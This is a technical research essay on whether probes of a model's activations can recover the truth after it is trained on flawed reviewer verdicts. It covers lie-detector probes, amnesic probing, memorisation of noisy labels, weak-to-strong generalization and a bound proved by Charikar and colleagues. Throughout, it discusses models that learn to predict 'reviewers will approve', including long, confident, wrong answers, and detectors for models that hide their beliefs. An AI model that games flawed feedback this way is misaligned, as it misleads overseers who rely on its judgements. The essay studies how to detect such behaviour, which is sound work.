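A test of the second claim should use a simple probe, few labels, and test answers that differ in kind from those used to fit the probe. There is no agreed threshold for "few", but a sensible comparison is the number of labels the same probe would need if it worked from the raw text. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a related measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The labels take more bits to transmit if the probe is complicated or needs many examples, even if its final accuracy is the same.

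Many probes fail when the kind of input changes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a well-known truth probe on a model with about 33 billion parameters. The probe classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, although that subject had been left out of its training. When they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. Training on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, among other data, raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent. The probes were small neural networks, and linear probes might have transferred better, but the original scores clearly did not come from a general representation of truth.

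Levinstein and Herrmann explain that this is hard to avoid because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. Many other properties coincide with truth on those statements, such as being commonly believed or being "believed by person X". In the company's case, a probe might pick up "reviewers would approve this" instead of truth. In the earlier example with systematic errors, such a probe would have an AUROC of 0.8 and still be wrong about every long, confident, incorrect answer. The test has to include answers like these, with labels from a better source than the reviewers.

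von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a test of this sort. They had three language models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight published probes they tried failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when they had to compare correct and incorrect answers given under the same character. A probe that works on ordinary statements may thus be tracking what some speaker holds to be true.

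### Changing the activations

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the model's activations, because the question is causal. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fit a linear probe for a property, remove the direction it relies on from the activations, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the network on the edited activations. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

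Elazar and colleagues deleted information from BERT, an early language model, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech cut its accuracy from 94 to 12 per cent, while deleting random directions cut it to 56. A probe on one layer could also identify where phrases begin, with 85 per cent accuracy against 59 for guessing. Yet deleting that information slightly improved word prediction, so word prediction didn't depend on it at that layer. The researchers also conclude that BERT uses grammatical links between words, but the evidence for that is weaker, because they had to delete 738 directions, nearly all there were, and random deletion did almost as much damage.

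Newer models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations read by a probe for truth into thousands of features. Of the 100 features that mattered most to the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features that mattered to both flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent. The shared features therefore influence the model's answers, but in a closer look at 800 statements, deleting them did not make the answers more accurate, and nearly all the flips went from "true" to "false".

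*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that altering some middle-layer activations changed the count, even though probes could read little about the count from those activations. A model might therefore use the target in a form that no simple probe can read. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the relationship between what can be read and what affects the output also varies by model. In one model, concepts could be read from directions in its activations, but those directions could only weakly change its words.

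This test is harder to interpret when a model imitates its raters' mistakes. Suppose the company's model computes whether an answer is correct and whether it is long and confident, and approves it if either is true. If researchers switch the first judgement from "incorrect" to "correct", the model will change its verdict on the 300 ordinary incorrect answers. Its verdict on the 200 long, confident incorrect answers will stay the same, because it already approves them. Someone who tested only those 200 would wrongly conclude that the model ignores correctness.

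### What philosophers ask for

Harding proposes three criteria for a model to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The first criterion fails if no probe can recover the property from the activations. The second fails if erasing the property, while leaving others roughly intact, doesn't make the output worse in the way one would expect. For example, after "the man with the children", erasing information about singular and plural should leave a model about as likely to produce "is" as "are". If it switches to "was" and "were" instead, the researchers have probably disturbed something else.

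Misrepresentation is the most useful of the three for the company because testing for it can separate a model that shares its reviewers' mistake from one that only imitates it. The test is to take an input that the model gets wrong, push the activations towards the true label and see whether the output improves. If the model approves a long, wrong answer because it represents the answer as correct, the push should make it reject the answer. If it already represents the answer as incorrect and approves it because reviewers would, the representation doesn't need correcting.

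But "improves" depends on the task. Harding defines representation relative to a task and a measure of success at it, and the company's model could be judging correctness or predicting reviewers' verdicts. An internal state might be active both for correct answers and for long, confident, wrong ones. This state misrepresents the wrong answers if the task is to judge correctness, but if the task is to predict verdicts, it represents "reviewers will approve" without any error. Baker and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity in the brain area that responds to faces and, they suppose for the sake of argument, to electrical outlets that look like faces. Responding to an outlet is a mistake only if the area's job is to detect people. Training rewarded the model for predicting verdicts, which favours reading the state as "reviewers will approve", although pretraining may have shaped it for other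 purposes.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects part of this approach. It argues that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general, and that a criterion of misrepresentation is unnecessary because representing or misrepresenting something doesn't by itself explain success or failure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the approach more support. It describes a small network that treats two different inputs as the same, which plausibly helps to explain a wrong output. The criterion seems worth keeping for a model trained on flawed feedback, since the dispute is about what the model's errors consist of.

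Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set conditions for something closer to belief. All four come in degrees:

| Condition | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are wrong on settled facts that the model should know |
| Coherence | A statement and its negation both come out true, or a rewording changes the reading |
| Uniformity | The same probe works for numbers but not for cities |
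| Use | Altering the representation doesn't affect the output in the way a belief would |

The last condition excludes information that the probe's designer has but the model doesn't. In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says, but those predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on the opposite view.

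A prediction of what reviewers will say could meet most of these conditions. It might work across subjects, and the model certainly uses it. It would fail the coherence condition if reviewers approved both a confident claim and its confident denial, but not if they were consistently wrong. Methods that look for truth by coherence alone, without labels, have the same weakness. The remaining test is accuracy on the disputed answers, but Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition is hardest to apply there because they limit it to questions with known answers. The company can test accuracy on disputed answers only where it has a better check than its reviewers, such as running a program or looking up a passage.

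### Both at once, or neither

A model may well represent both the truth and the expected verdict. To show this, researchers would need two probes that disagree on long, confident, wrong answers, with one matching the labels for truth and the other matching the labels for the expected verdict. Ideally, they could also change one probe's reading without changing the other's. Harding suggests that if every attempt to change one also changes the other, it may be indeterminate whether the activations represent the truth or the expected verdict. Probes also tend to be weakest where a model's output differs from what it represents. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on thirteen models trained to hide beliefs that their written reasoning revealed. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models merely told to lie.

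At the other extreme, the target may need a concept that the model lacks. If an answer is correct only because of a laboratory result that never appeared in the training data, or a proof the model can't follow, the model's activations won't encode whether the answer is correct. A probe may still score above chance by finding a correlate, such as cautious wording. With enough labels, the probe may even learn the concept itself, but it would be learning it from the labels rather than from the model's existing representations. Intermediate cases are likely to be common. A model could represent whether each step of an argument is valid without combining the steps into a verdict on the whole. A probe's success would then depend on whether it could combine them itself.

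### Where a representation came from

Even a convincing probe on the finished model doesn't show that the flawed feedback taught it anything. The model may have inherited the representation from pretraining, or learned it from the corrupted labels, which is possible when their errors are random. Likewise, a failed probe may mean that training damaged a representation or that there never was one. Fitting the same kind of probe at several stages helps to tell these histories apart:

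| History | Untrained network | Base model | Model trained on the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from pretraining | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Learned from the corrupted labels | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Present, then damaged | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Never present | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A probe "fails" here if it does no better than a baseline probe fitted to the raw input, even if it beats chance. A network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input, so a probe can often decode labels from an untrained network at well above chance. Only the margin over the baseline can count as something the network learned. In practice the entries are also matters of degree, since a model may inherit a weak representation and then strengthen it.

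Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) show in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* how easily the first two histories can be confused. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8 per cent accuracy, almost the same as from a network trained on mixed tenses. When they started similar networks from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Most of the information about tense had come from the pretrained vectors. The company could run a comparable check by training a copy of its base model on shuffled verdicts. If a probe for correctness improves as much on that copy as on the model trained on the real verdicts, the content of the verdicts wasn't responsible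 for the improvement.

Damage is harder to establish because training can move information to another layer or direction, so a probe fitted to the base model may fail on the trained one even though the information survives. Researchers should fit new probes at every layer before concluding that information is lost. They should also check whether the probe itself is at fault. *Before the Choice* traced one failure to a design that made its probe insensitive to which label was which. Wen and colleagues fitted a probe to their model's wrong programs and it performed near chance, which is compatible with either of the last two rows. A matching probe on the model before RLHF would help to decide between them.

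### Whether there is a target at all

These tests need true labels to compare against. A program either meets its specification or doesn't, even if nobody has checked. Levinstein and Herrmann list claims that no one could label true or false as safely, such as that Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time or that France is hexagonal. Much human feedback makes claims of this kind, such as that one reply is friendlier than another.

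One view is that people often have no preference before they make such judgements, and that the one they form depends on how the question is put. The participants who missed Wu's swaps fit this view, and so do the raters who contradicted themselves. Where the view is right, there is no prior preference against which a label could be wrong. An error rate then has no meaning, and a model that predicts the spread of people's reactions has learned everything there is to learn.

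The opposing view treats unstable answers as noisy readings of something stable. A rater who scores the same greeting differently each time might still reliably prefer it to an insult, and the professionals in *GDPval* agreed with each other clearly more often than chance. Failing to notice a swapped answer may show inattention rather than the lack of a reason for the original choice. Trainers can also define the target, for instance as what a person would choose after an hour with all the relevant facts. People seem to have something like this in mind when they complain that a confident tone fooled a reviewer. But an hour with a different selection of facts might lead the same person to a different choice, so the target would depend partly on the procedure.

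People sometimes disagree because they misjudge a preference they share and sometimes because their preferences differ, and repeated judgements can help to show which. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two replies. They might all share one preference and misjudge it 40 per cent of the time, or they might belong to two groups with settled, opposite preferences. A single round of judgements would look the same either way. If the same people judge again with more time, the majority should grow if they share a preference, but each person should repeat their answer if they belong to two groups. With two groups, each person has a target but the group as a whole has no single one, and a reward model trained on everyone's choices would average their preferences.

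If the answers neither converge nor repeat, it is hard to see what a hidden target could be, and there is nothing to measure accuracy against. Coherence can still be tested, as Herrmann and Levinstein note about questions whose answers nobody knows. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. Similarly, a probe that ranks reply A above B and B above C should rank A above C, whether or not anyone's preferences determine the correct ranking.

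## Networks trained from scratch on randomly wrong labels

A probe that finds the intended target in a language model may only be finding what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers can rule this out by training a network from random weights on only the corrupted labels. They have mostly done this with small image classifiers and labels they deliberately corrupted at random.

Networks trained from scratch can fit any labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks trained with the usual settings fitted a standard set of photographs perfectly, even after random labels replaced all the real ones. They also perfectly fitted every mixture of real and random labels tested. Researchers call this memorisation, and it usually makes a network much worse at classifying new images.

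Evenly spread random errors don't change which classifier is best, so the labels don't make that result inevitable. But a network that memorises fits each picture's label separately, including the wrong ones, and this can cause errors on new pictures.

### The pattern comes before the errors

Networks learn right labels faster than wrong ones. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that they learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues trained networks on several image datasets with half the labels randomly reassigned. Partway through training, the networks gave many of the mislabelled images their true labels.

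Stephenson and colleagues explain this by looking at how training changes the weights. Take one unit in the last hidden layer and the weight that connects it to the class "cat". The part of the weight's update that depends on the labels is proportional to the average, over all training images, of

L(x) × (φ(x) − φ̄)

Here L(x) is 1 if image x has the label "cat" and 0 otherwise, φ(x) is the unit's activation on that image, and φ̄ is its average activation on all images. Images correctly labelled "cat" share features, so their activations tend to differ from the average in the same direction, and their contributions add up. Images wrongly labelled "cat" are a random sample of everything else, so their contributions largely cancel. The rest of the update is close to zero at the start, because an untrained network gives every class about the same probability. The wrong labels therefore have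 little effect on early training.

This doesn't last, because once the network fits the correctly labelled images, they change the weights very little, while the mislabelled images still produce large errors. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured this effect with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. The mislabelled images contributed about as much to the weight updates as all the others together, and pushed the weights in nearly the opposite direction.

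### Where the wrong labels end up

In one network trained by Stephenson and colleagues, the early layers still grouped mislabelled images by their true class after 1,000 passes through the training data, but the later layers had regrouped them by the labels used in training. Resetting only one late layer to its weights from earlier in training brought the network back to more than 90 per cent of its best accuracy on new images. This suggests that memorisation happens mainly in the later layers.

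Maini and colleagues dispute this. They reset one layer at a time and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the layer's retraining had excluded those images. The researchers traced the memory of a typical image to about five neurons or channels, scattered across layers.

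The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because both results could hold for the same network. The experiments used different networks and different amounts of label noise, and their main results measure different things. Stephenson and colleagues restored accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues tested whether the wrong labels persisted on the training images. Neither result shows how much information about the true class a probe could still read from a network that has finished memorising the wrong labels.

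### A probe built from the corrupted labels

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) set out two rival hypotheses about why networks trained on corrupted labels do badly on new images. The first is that training irretrievably reorganises every layer to fit those labels, so the network loses the information it needs to do better. The second is that at least one layer keeps that information, but the network's output doesn't reflect it well. If the second is right, a probe on that layer should beat the network on true labels. They call this probe accuracy latent generalization.

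Their probe, the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier, works on one layer at a time:

1. Run all the training images through the finished network and record the layer's activations.
2. Sort the activations by label, using the same corrupted labels that trained the network.
3. For each class, add the negative of every activation vector, which centres the set on zero. Then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99 per cent of the variation. These directions span the class's subspace.
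4. For a new image, project its activation vector x onto each subspace and measure the angle between x and its projection. The class with the smallest angle wins.

If p₁, …, pₖ are the directions for a class, at right angles to each other and of length one, the angle θ satisfies

cos²θ = [(x·p₁)² + … + (x·pₖ)²] / |x|²

The probe therefore chooses the class whose directions capture the most of x. Unlike a standard probe, it isn't trained to predict the labels. That may be why wrong labels affect it less, though Ketha and Ramaswamy say the reasons for its success are still largely unclear.

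They tested four kinds of network on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs in 10, 100 or 200 classes (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet). They relabelled 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the training images at random. Some images received their original label by chance, so with ten classes the share of wrong labels was 18, 36, 54, 72 or 90 per cent. They trained each network until it fitted at least 99 per cent of the labels or had made 500 passes through the data. The table gives percentage accuracy on new images with true labels, averaged over three runs.

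| Network and images | Network, 40% relabelled | Corrupted-label probe | True-label probe | Network, 80% relabelled | Corrupted-label probe | True-label probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 73 | 96 | 97 | 32 | 83 | 96 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 40 | 50 | 53 | 20 | 32 | 48 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 69 | 95 | 97 | 28 | 85 | 96 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 61 | 82 | 82 | 26 | 74 | 80 |
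| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 18 | 29 | 44 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 21 | 31 | 35 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 8 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 52 | 62 | 68 | 20 | 44 | 66 |

The corrupted-label probe is the more striking of the two, because it uses the same images and labels as the network and still does better. With 20 to 80 per cent of images relabelled, it beat the network in every case except ResNet-18 with 20 per cent relabelled, where it scored 67.1 per cent and the network 67.4. On CIFAR-100 with 80 per cent relabelled, AlexNet's probe beat the network by 45 per cent in relative terms, but it scored only 5 per cent against the network's 3.4. True labels also slightly influenced the probe's figures, because each is for the best layer, which Ketha and Ramaswamy picked by its accuracy on the test images.

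After training, the true-label probe rebuilds the subspaces using the correct label for every training image. This tests whether the information is present at all. It gives little evidence about whether anyone could extract it with few true labels, since the probe needs 50,000 or more, enough to train a good network in the first place.

Other probes did about as well overall, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and a method that compares an image's activations with the average for each class. No probe was consistently best, so the result doesn't depend on this particular geometric method.

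### What an untrained network already provides

Comparing the probe with the network's output is a weak test, because memorisation has badly damaged that output. A fairer baseline is the same probe on the same network before training. Ketha and Ramaswamy ran this control, and its results change how the table should be interpreted.

Networks with random weights keep much of the information in an image. The corrupted-label probe on these networks was already more accurate than the fully trained network's output, except when 20 per cent of images or fewer had been relabelled. In most cases the probe was even more accurate on the trained network, so training on the corrupted labels had improved the activations. But there were exceptions where the noise was heaviest. With 80 per cent of the digit images relabelled, the probe on the fully connected network was more accurate before training than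 after it, so the 51-point gain in the table is not evidence that this network learned the digits from its labels.

ResNet-18 is another doubtful case. Ketha and Ramaswamy followed their networks through training in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. They found that the probe did best on ResNet-18's earliest layers, which have 16,384 activations each. At high noise, the probe on these layers of the untrained network was already more accurate than the network itself ever became. In one of these layers, probe accuracy hardly changed during training. Most of the gain there seems to come from the images and the probe.

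The comparison with the control is more favourable with true-label probes. In every network tested, at least one layer scored higher after training on corrupted labels than before training. But when Ketha and Ramaswamy relabelled all the training images at random, a true-label probe still identified the digits with 95 per cent accuracy. Those labels contained no information about the digits, so a high score on a true-label probe can't show that a network learned the target from its labels.

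There is good evidence that these networks make poor use of what their layers contain. There is weaker evidence that they learned the target from noisy labels and then kept it, mainly from cases with low or moderate noise where the trained layers clearly outperformed the untrained ones.

### Passing the probe's accuracy to the network

In most networks, probe accuracy and network accuracy rose together early in training. After the peak, as the network memorised the wrong labels, its own accuracy fell steeply, while the accuracy of probes on the best layers usually fell less and then levelled off.

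The minimum-angle probe isn't linear, because its score adds up squares, so it could be finding information that the network's own last step, which is linear, can't use. To check, Ketha and Ramaswamy built a linear version that keeps only one direction v for each class, the direction in which that class's activations vary most, pointed towards the class's average. For an input with activations x, it predicts the class with the largest x·v. This linear probe often did better than the original, especially at high noise, but much worse on the early layers of ResNet-18. It also beat logistic regression in most layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression does worse because it is trained to fit the corrupted labels, as the network was.

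The linear probe also offers a simple way to repair the network. A classifier's last step multiplies the final hidden layer's activations by a table of weights, with one row per class, adds a constant for each class and chooses the largest result. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced each row with that class's direction v and set the constants to zero. This requires no further training or true labels, and the network then makes exactly the same predictions as the linear probe on the final hidden layer.

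In most networks, this edit immediately raised accuracy on new images once memorisation had set in. In several networks that were checked, the edited version agreed with about as many of the corrupted training labels as were correct, as expected if it had stopped reproducing the errors. The edit failed on ResNet-18, and lowered its accuracy when few labels were wrong, because predictions from that network's late layers were no more accurate than its output. No comparable edit exists yet for early layers.

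Further training on the same labels tends to weaken the repair. When Ketha and Ramaswamy made the edit after 40 passes and then trained for 60 more, accuracy usually fell again, though in most cases it ended higher than it would have without the edit. In one case it ended lower than it would have without the edit. Each result comes from a single run.

### Stopping before the errors

If a network learns the correct pattern before it fits the wrong labels, one remedy is early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits the errors. This can outperform the probe. On digits with 80 per cent relabelled, the fully connected network was over 90 per cent accurate at its best point in training, compared with 83 per cent for the corrupted-label probe at the end. On CIFAR-100, however, the probe beat the best early-stopped network when less than 60 per cent of images were relabelled.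 Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved in 2020 that early stopping makes training robust to label noise, and that a network has to move far from its starting weights to fit the wrong labels.

The trainer still has to know when to stop. With random errors, a held-out set of uncleaned labels is enough. If a share e of those labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes, a network with true accuracy a agrees with a share

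a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(K − 1)

of them, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and 36 per cent of labels wrong, this comes to 0.04 + 0.6a, so agreement peaks exactly when true accuracy does. With systematic errors it needn't. The company's held-out verdicts would contain the same mistakes about long, confident answers as its training verdicts, and agreement with them would keep rising as the model learned those mistakes.

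Early-learning regularisation, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, also relies on networks learning real patterns before wrong labels. It adds a term to the training penalty that holds the network to what it learned early on, so training can continue without the network memorising the wrong labels. More general kinds of regularisation, which limit how closely a network can fit its data, may also help. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* found that some of them hinder memorisation without impairing the learning of real patterns.

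### The mislabelled examples themselves

Accuracy on new images doesn't show how a network processes an example whose wrong label it has memorised. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied this in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained one from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with 5 per cent of the training answers wrong. For example, the training data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

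The order of learning was the same as in images. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct first digit for almost all the training sums labelled with wrong answers. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them. Du and colleagues applied the network's own output weights to the activations of the third of its four layers. On the memorised sums, this gave the correct first digit about 50 per cent of the time and the memorised wrong one about 10 per cent. Always guessing the most common digit would be right about 22 per cent of the time. At the fourth layer, the same method gave the correct digit about 0 per cent of the time and the memorised one about 100 per cent. The method doesn't train a probe, so the correct digits can't have come from a probe that learned to add.

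A second task suggests why the correct answer survives. The network had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which require working out who the mentor is. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the network became substantially worse at recalling its memorised wrong answers, even though it could have learned those by linking each question directly to its answer. The memorised exceptions depended on the general method of identifying the mentor first, so the network still needed that method.

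Probes of image networks vary widely in how often they recover the true labels of mislabelled training images. Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the corrupted-label probe to the training images, using the layer where it did best on new images. When 40 per cent of the training labels had been corrupted, the probe restored the true label on 91 per cent of the mislabelled images for the convolutional network on digits, 79 per cent on clothing and 12 per cent on CIFAR-10. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100 it restored only 0.4 per cent, although it beat that network by 11 points on new images. A probe that judges new answers fairly well could therefore still fail to find the errors in a company's existing verdicts.

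### Errors that a network finds easy to learn

All these networks are small by current standards. The largest that Ketha and Ramaswamy used has about 40 million weights. They also switched off most of the usual regularisation, and doing so lowers accuracy even with true labels. When they added dropout, a common form of regularisation, to some of the networks, the probe results changed little. A more serious limit is that the label errors were uniformly random, which human errors often are not.

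Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, tested other kinds of label error. In one test, they moved 80 per cent of the CIFAR-100 labels to the next class on the list, so that the most common label for every class was wrong. They then trained a ResNet-18 with DivideMix, a method that treats examples with suspect labels as unlabelled. The network classified only 0.2 per cent of new images correctly, but a linear probe on its activations, fitted with true labels for 10 per cent of the data, classified 76.1 per cent correctly. The network had learned to distinguish the classes but gave them the wrong labels, an error that a modest number of true labels could correct.

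The company's reviewers make a different sort of error, giving the same label to correct answers and to long, confident, wrong ones. Another of Li and colleagues' tests comes closer to this. They added a pink pixel to each photograph and made its position the target, while the wrong labels gave the object in the photograph instead. When 75 per cent of the labels were wrong, a probe on a fully connected network still found the pixel's position every time. A probe on a convolutional network, a design well suited to recognising objects, was right only 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. The convolutional network had the same labels, but the errors were easier for it to learn than the target, and after training a probe could recover almost nothing of the target.

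## Pretrained models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

A network that starts from random weights has to learn the task entirely from its corrupted labels. A pretrained language model may already be able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, in which case the labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction to use. Weak-to-strong training measures how well flawed labels do this.

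### A small model in place of the reviewers

If human reviewers can't tell whether an answer is correct, researchers often have no true labels for scoring a model trained on the reviewers' verdicts. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks with known answers and using a small language model as the fallible supervisor. For each task, they fine-tuned the small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on these weak labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels to serve as the performance ceiling.

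They then scored all three models on true labels and calculated the PGR. The models were base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The researchers turned 22 language tasks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. The other tasks were to find the best first move in a chess puzzle and to predict which of two answers people had preferred in the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

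Plain fine-tuning on the weak labels nearly always produced a student more accurate than its supervisor. On the language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20 per cent even when a very weak supervisor trained a much larger student, and often above 50 per cent for the largest students. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 per cent when the two models were close in size. For a given chess supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

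Students recovered the least of the gap in reward modelling, the task most like the company's. They usually recovered about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20 per cent. If the supervisor were 60 per cent accurate and the ceiling were 70 per cent, a PGR of 10 per cent would put the student at 61 per cent. The "true" labels in this task were human preferences, which contain errors too. Random errors in the test labels wouldn't lower the PGR, because they shrink every difference in accuracy by the same factor, but systematic errors could distort it in either direction.

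These results date from 2023 and today's models are far more capable, so the contrast between tasks is more informative than the exact percentages. Burns and colleagues didn't explain the contrast, but one of their experiments suggests a possible reason. Before training the student on the weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT comparisons, without showing which answer people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. The student may have needed a better representation of the subject before weak labels could identify the right part of it. Separately, adding a training term that rewards confident predictions raised the median PGR on language tasks to nearly 80 per cent for the largest gap between models, but it didn't work in every setting.

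The language results may also overstate how well weak supervision would work on harder problems. Pretraining data probably contained questions much like the test questions, along with people's answers. When Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, the largest models came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on many tasks. Those models could already do the tasks, and almost any hint would have been enough to get them to do so. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to elicit. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise image models pretrained without category labels. These models still did much better than AlexNet.

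### Probing a model trained on weak labels

The PGR measures what comes out of the student. To see what had happened inside, Burns and colleagues fitted linear probes with true labels to the final activations of two models, the base model and the same model after training on weak labels. They averaged accuracy over a subset of the language tasks:

| Model | What gives the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
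| Base model | Probe fitted to true labels | 72% |
| Model trained on weak labels | Probe fitted to true labels | 78% |
| Model trained on true labels | The model's own output | 82% |

Training on flawed labels made the target easier to read from the model's activations. The probe's score rose from 72 on the base model to 78 on the weakly trained model, closing 60 per cent of the gap between the base model's probe and full training on true labels. Both probes had true labels, so the rise must come from the change in the activations. The second probe also clearly beat the weakly trained model's own output, but that is weaker evidence because the model didn't have true labels. Burns and colleagues relate the improvement to a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that models trained on biased labels can give very biased outputs while still representing the intended concept well.

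This result comes closest in the experiment to answering the company's question directly, and it is encouraging. Flawed feedback doesn't necessarily damage the representation of the target, and here it seems to have improved it. But the probe's average accuracy over all questions doesn't show how it did where the supervisor was wrong. If the supervisor was right on 70 per cent of questions, a probe could get 95 per cent of those right and only 38 per cent of the rest, and still score 78 per cent overall. A company whose reviewers approve long, confident, wrong answers would need to know the probe's accuracy on those answers.

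It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels. Fine-tuning gives a model practice with a task's format and subject whether or not the labels are any good, and the gain from training on unlabelled comparisons shows that such practice can help. Training a third copy on shuffled weak labels would help to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of practice. The 72 per cent score also isn't a limit on what the base model represents, since a nonlinear probe, or one on an earlier layer, might have scored higher. The result is best read as evidence that weak training can make the target easier for a probe to read, while the knowledge itself probably comes from pretraining.

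### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student trained to match a weaker supervisor must outperform it, by an amount that can be measured without true labels.

Their student has a fixed representation, such as a pretrained network's last activations, and training only chooses a readout, meaning a function that turns the activations into an answer. Write w for the supervisor's function, s for the student's and t for the target, and let D(f, g) be the average squared difference between two functions over all inputs. The proof needs three conditions:

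- The available readouts form a convex set, so any weighted average of two readouts is also a readout. This is true of all linear readouts.
- The target is one of them, which means that the student's representation is good enough to express it simply.
- Training finds the readout s that makes D(s, w) as small as possible.

It then follows that

D(s, t) ≤ D(w, t) − D(s, w)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's squared error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's squared error is at most 0.12.

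The reason is geometric if we treat each function as a point and D as the squared distance between points. The supervisor lies outside the set of readouts, and the student is the point in the set nearest to it. The set also contains the target and the straight line from the student to the target. If the angle at the student between this line and the line to the supervisor were less than a right angle, some point on the line to the target would be nearer to the supervisor than the student is. This is impossible because the student is the nearest point in the set. The angle is therefore at least a right angle, so in the triangle formed by the three points, the squared distance from the supervisor to the target is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

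In symbols, let ⟨f, g⟩ be the average product of two functions. For a small step λ towards the target, the function s + λ(t − s) is still an available readout, so it can't be closer to w than s is:

D(s + λ(t − s), w) − D(s, w) = λ²D(s, t) − 2λ⟨w − s, t − s⟩ ≥ 0

Dividing by λ and letting it shrink to zero gives ⟨w − s, t − s⟩ ≤ 0. Expanding the supervisor's error around s gives

D(w, t) = D(s, w) + D(s, t) − 2⟨w − s, t − s⟩

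The last term is nonnegative, so D(w, t) is at least D(s, w) + D(s, t), which rearranges to the theorem.

Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the disagreement in synthetic regression tasks and in predicting molecular properties. They also proved a version of the bound for less ideal conditions. If the best readout misses the target by a squared error of ε, the bound loosens by a term proportional to √ε. An ε of only 0.01 makes √ε 0.1, so depending on the constant, this term could exceed the whole gain of 0.08. Another term accounts for the limited number of labels, and halving it takes sixteen times as many labels.

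The company's verdicts are approvals and rejections, and developers don't usually use squared error to train models on such labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of error measures that includes cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classification. It also partly relaxes the convexity condition by letting the student be a weighted average of k strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

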